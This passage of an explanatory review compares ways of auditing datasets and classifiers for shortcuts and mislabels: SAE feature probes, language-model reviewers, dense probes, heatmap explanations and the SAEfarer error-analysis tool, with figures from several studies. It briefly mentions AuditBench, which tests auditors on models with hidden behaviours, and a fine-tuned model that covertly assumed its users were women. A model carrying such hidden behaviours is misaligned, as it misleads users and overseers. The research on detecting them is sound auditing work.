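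This argument is persuasive for shortcuts, although the evidence from audits is thin. Kantamneni and colleagues say that baselines could also have found the full stops and the wrong labels in CoLA. But in both cases they found the defect with a latent before looking for it with logistic regression. Someone who already knows about the full stops will recognise them in a list of tokens that also contains the letter Q. To find out whether the baseline would have led to the same discovery, a second team would have to use it without knowing about the defect. Kantamneni and Engels suggest a related benchmark, in which people do a lot of interpretability work in a short time, and think that SAEs might perform best on it.

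### Personal data in messages to Rakuten

The most prominent success of SAE probes in industry was also on a prediction task. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes classifiers that detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Employees of both companies ran the study, so Goodfire again had a commercial interest in a good result.

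Real messages are private, so the team trained on synthetic messages in English and Japanese and tested on real ones. The SAE probes found more of the personal data than the dense probes, including dense probes with attention pooling. They also generally did better when the team deliberately mislabelled between 1% and 50% of the personal data in the training set. But DeBERTa, a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task, matched the SAE probes when a prediction had to cover exactly the right words, and beat them when covering half of the words was enough.

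Goodfire offers several reasons why its results differ from the benchmark's. Its probes classified single tokens rather than whole texts, much of the data was in Japanese, and the SAE was small relative to the model's activations, so it probably split fewer concepts. The language may well matter, because the SAE probes had no advantage on English messages from the training distribution.

Synthetic data often contains accidental cues, so a probe that relies on fewer of them should lose less accuracy on real messages. That might explain why the SAE probes did well, but the study does not report which latents they used. The SAE probe cost about a tenth as much as prompting GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as prompting Claude Opus 4.1, at comparable accuracy, but dense probes on the same model would save about as much.

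### SAE features against a language-model reviewer

An auditor who wants readable findings can also ask a language model what is odd about the texts. Jiang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, used this way, with their SAE method, which had recovered links planted in ten of 1,000 texts, such as the one between Croatian and emojis. Gemini could find a link when the texts were in one order and miss it when they were in another, even with the randomness in its answers turned off.

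They then planted links in 10,000 texts and asked the reviewer to read the texts in ten batches of 1,000, listing up to ten correlations per batch. The table shows the number of batches in which the reviewer reported each link.

| Planted link | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and an academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
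| Economics and conservative views | 1 | 3 | 6 |

A reviewer this unreliable can still be useful if the auditor runs it repeatedly. If each pass has a 10% chance of finding a link, and the passes are independent, ten passes have a 65% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). They would also use ten times the tokens and produce a longer list of false leads.

The SAE method also had to meet a lower standard than the reviewer. The researchers counted a pair of latents as a success if the descriptions contained keywords such as "Slavic" and "emoji", which they chose because they knew what they had planted. An auditor without that knowledge would have to recognise the pair among all the others on the list. The reviewer had to state the link itself, in at most ten findings per batch.

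On real data, the researchers checked whether the reported pairs of concepts occurred together. A language model judged which texts contained each concept in 5,000 internet comments and a sample of the Pile, and the researchers recalculated the normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) from those judgments. The SAE method's pairs generally scored higher than those from the reviewer or a topic model. Some of the reviewer's findings were wrong, such as a link between criticism of media bias and Russian interference in elections, which had an NPMI of 0. Others were true but obvious, such as medical studies using medical terminology.

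The reviewer sometimes found the same thing as the SAE method. One of the paper's two main examples from the Pile is a link between question-and-answer latents and software latents. According to a caption, a language model failed to find similar links, but the appendix lists one that the reviewer found between programming languages and a question-and-answer format, with an NPMI of 0.84.

### What the lower cost covers

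Jiang and colleagues also report that their method is 2 to 8 times cheaper than language models, but they measured this on a different task, describing how datasets differ. The language-model methods compared the texts pair by pair, then either summarised or clustered the differences. The table gives total tokens in millions.

| Datasets compared | SAE features | Language model, summaries | Language model, clusters |
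|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from many chat models | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| Answers from two chat models | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Answers to coding questions under different instructions | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

The saving is large when the same texts are used in many comparisons, because the reader model processes each text only once. An auditor who compares two classes only once should expect to use about half as many tokens. These numbers also exclude the cost of training the SAE, and the cost per token varies between models.

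When the task was to find what distinguished one model's answers from those of nine others, more of the SAE method's findings held up than of the black-box findings, and together they covered more of the answers. When the task was to compare two datasets, which is closer to auditing two classes, a similar share of each method's findings held up, and the SAE method's findings covered the same amount or slightly less.

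### Stronger reviewers

The team chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it was cheap. In a simpler test, they asked GPT-5 to name the main difference between two sets of texts. GPT-5 also graded how close each answer was to the truth, from 0 to 1. On film genres, GPT-5's answers scored 0.90 and the five highest-ranked latents averaged 0.75. On differences in tone, GPT-5 scored 0.78 and the latents 0.80. A stronger model can match or beat the latents when the difference appears throughout the dataset, but this test does not show how well it would find a link in 1% of the texts.

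The closest thing to an independent repeat comes from Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They compared improved versions of both approaches on answers from pairs of models, and checked every finding on 500 new prompts. The frequency f of a finding is the share of prompts on which it applies to one of the answers, and its accuracy a is how often it then points to the right model. Jiang and colleagues had used a single score, the difference between the two models' rates, which equals

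f(2a − 1)

A finding that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.10, the same as one that applies to every prompt but is right 55% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. When accuracy and frequency were scored separately, the two approaches were similar on both.

However, the two methods produced different kinds of findings. When a new version of a Google model began to use more tables, the language-model method reported tables, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Such low-level descriptions are useful for finding formatting shortcuts. But only the language-model method detected that one fine-tuned model gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496, which a simple word count would also have revealed. Neither method detected that another model had learned to assume its users were women, because the assumption rarely showed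 in its answers.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the planted-link test with language models from late 2026, so the result may not hold for current reviewers. Language models can find faults in single examples. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to inspect tasks from 168 benchmarks, and the agents reported critical problems, such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions, in over 25.7% of them. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on two coding benchmarks by nearly 10%. Scores would rise if the flagged tasks were broken, but also if the agents tended to flag difficult ones. Reviewing examples one at a time is better suited to finding wrong labels than shortcuts, because each example of a shortcut can look fine on its own. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditors on models with hidden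 behaviours rather than on datasets. In those tests, black-box tools did best overall, while tools that read a model's internals helped with some of the models.

### Can people spot a shortcut they don't suspect?

All of these methods end with a person looking at evidence and deciding whether something is wrong. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this step with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants rated whether they would recommend dog breed classifiers for deployment, some of which relied on a shortcut that the researchers had planted. Only one of the two groups of participants knew that there might be shortcuts.

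Participants saw the classifier's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad produces a heatmap of the important pixels. TCAV measures how strongly the predictions depend on concepts named in advance. Influence functions pick out the training images that affected a prediction most. The table shows the median ratings, where 1 means "definitely not" and 5 means "definitely".

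| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Shortcut classifier, no warning | Shortcut classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the classifiers that used a shortcut. SmoothGrad and TCAV made people somewhat more cautious, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3. Influence functions had the same effect on ratings of sound classifiers, so they did not help people distinguish sound classifiers from faulty ones. Even with a warning, only participants who used TCAV rejected the faulty classifiers.

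In separate experiments on X-rays and dog photographs, Adebayo and colleagues found another risk with heatmaps, which often highlighted a planted tag even when the model did not rely on it. Both heatmaps and TCAV had trouble with a blurred background, a cue much harder to see than a tag.

The study did not include SAEs or rankings of dataset features. These might do better, because TCAV only tests concepts that a person thinks of, while an SAE supplies thousands that the person only needs to recognise. But the feature descriptions can be wrong, and the important feature may be far down the list. An experiment could test this by planting a shortcut in a dataset without telling the auditors what it is, giving some of them a feature list and others a black-box tool, and counting how many in each group find it in a fixed time.

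Later studies of SAE tools have mostly tested whether people can use them. The study for *ConceptViz* (2025), a browser for SAE features, evaluated the tool's components and workflow with 12 computer science students who had experience in language-model research. Such a study can improve the tool, but it doesn't show that people find unknown shortcuts with it.

### Combining features with error analysis

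An auditor doesn't have to choose between the two approaches. SAEfarer, the tool presented in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, uses readable features to organise a classifier's predictions and errors. For each SAE feature, it takes the texts in which the feature is active and shows their confusion matrix, a table of true labels against predictions. For the 650 texts that end in a full stop in the earlier example, and a classifier that uses nothing but the full stop, the matrix would be

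| | Predicted AI-written | Predicted human |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 450 | 0 |
| Human | 200 | 0 |

The column is empty because the classifier never predicts "human" when the feature is active. A legitimate feature can also produce an empty column, as words of praise might in a film review classifier. The 200 errors are more suspicious because they make up 31% of these texts, while the classifier is wrong on 14% of the texts without a final full stop.

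SAEfarer can rank all features by any cell of this matrix. An auditor could look for the features with the largest share of human texts predicted to be AI-written, or those with the most errors of any kind. The auditor can also rank features by prediction alone, which would put the full-stop feature at the top for "AI-written" even if the data held no counterexamples and the classifier made no errors.

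The tool's developers tried it with five PhD students who work on interpretability. Each spent half an hour exploring a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. They generally liked the rankings and gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100, but some doubted the quality of the SAE. They also came across features with high error rates where the classifier's errors seemed reasonable. The tool showed only a few words around each activation, so the students could not tell whether the classifier or the label was wrong. Several asked to see the whole text.

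The matrix includes every text in which a feature is active, even weakly, and weak activations are often less specific. One feature in the news classifier's SAE was strongly active on texts about nuclear weapons but weakly active on texts about international conflict in general. An auditor should therefore check whether an error pattern persists among the strong activations. The matrix also shows only a correlation, so a suspected shortcut still needs an editing test.

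Sorting errors by feature can't reveal a wrong label that the classifier has learned to reproduce. If a classifier trained on RVL-CDIP predicts "letter" for a memo that the archive filed as a letter, the prediction counts as correct because it matches the wrong label. An auditor might still notice the mistake by reading the examples that share a feature for memos, but the error rankings would not lead them to it.
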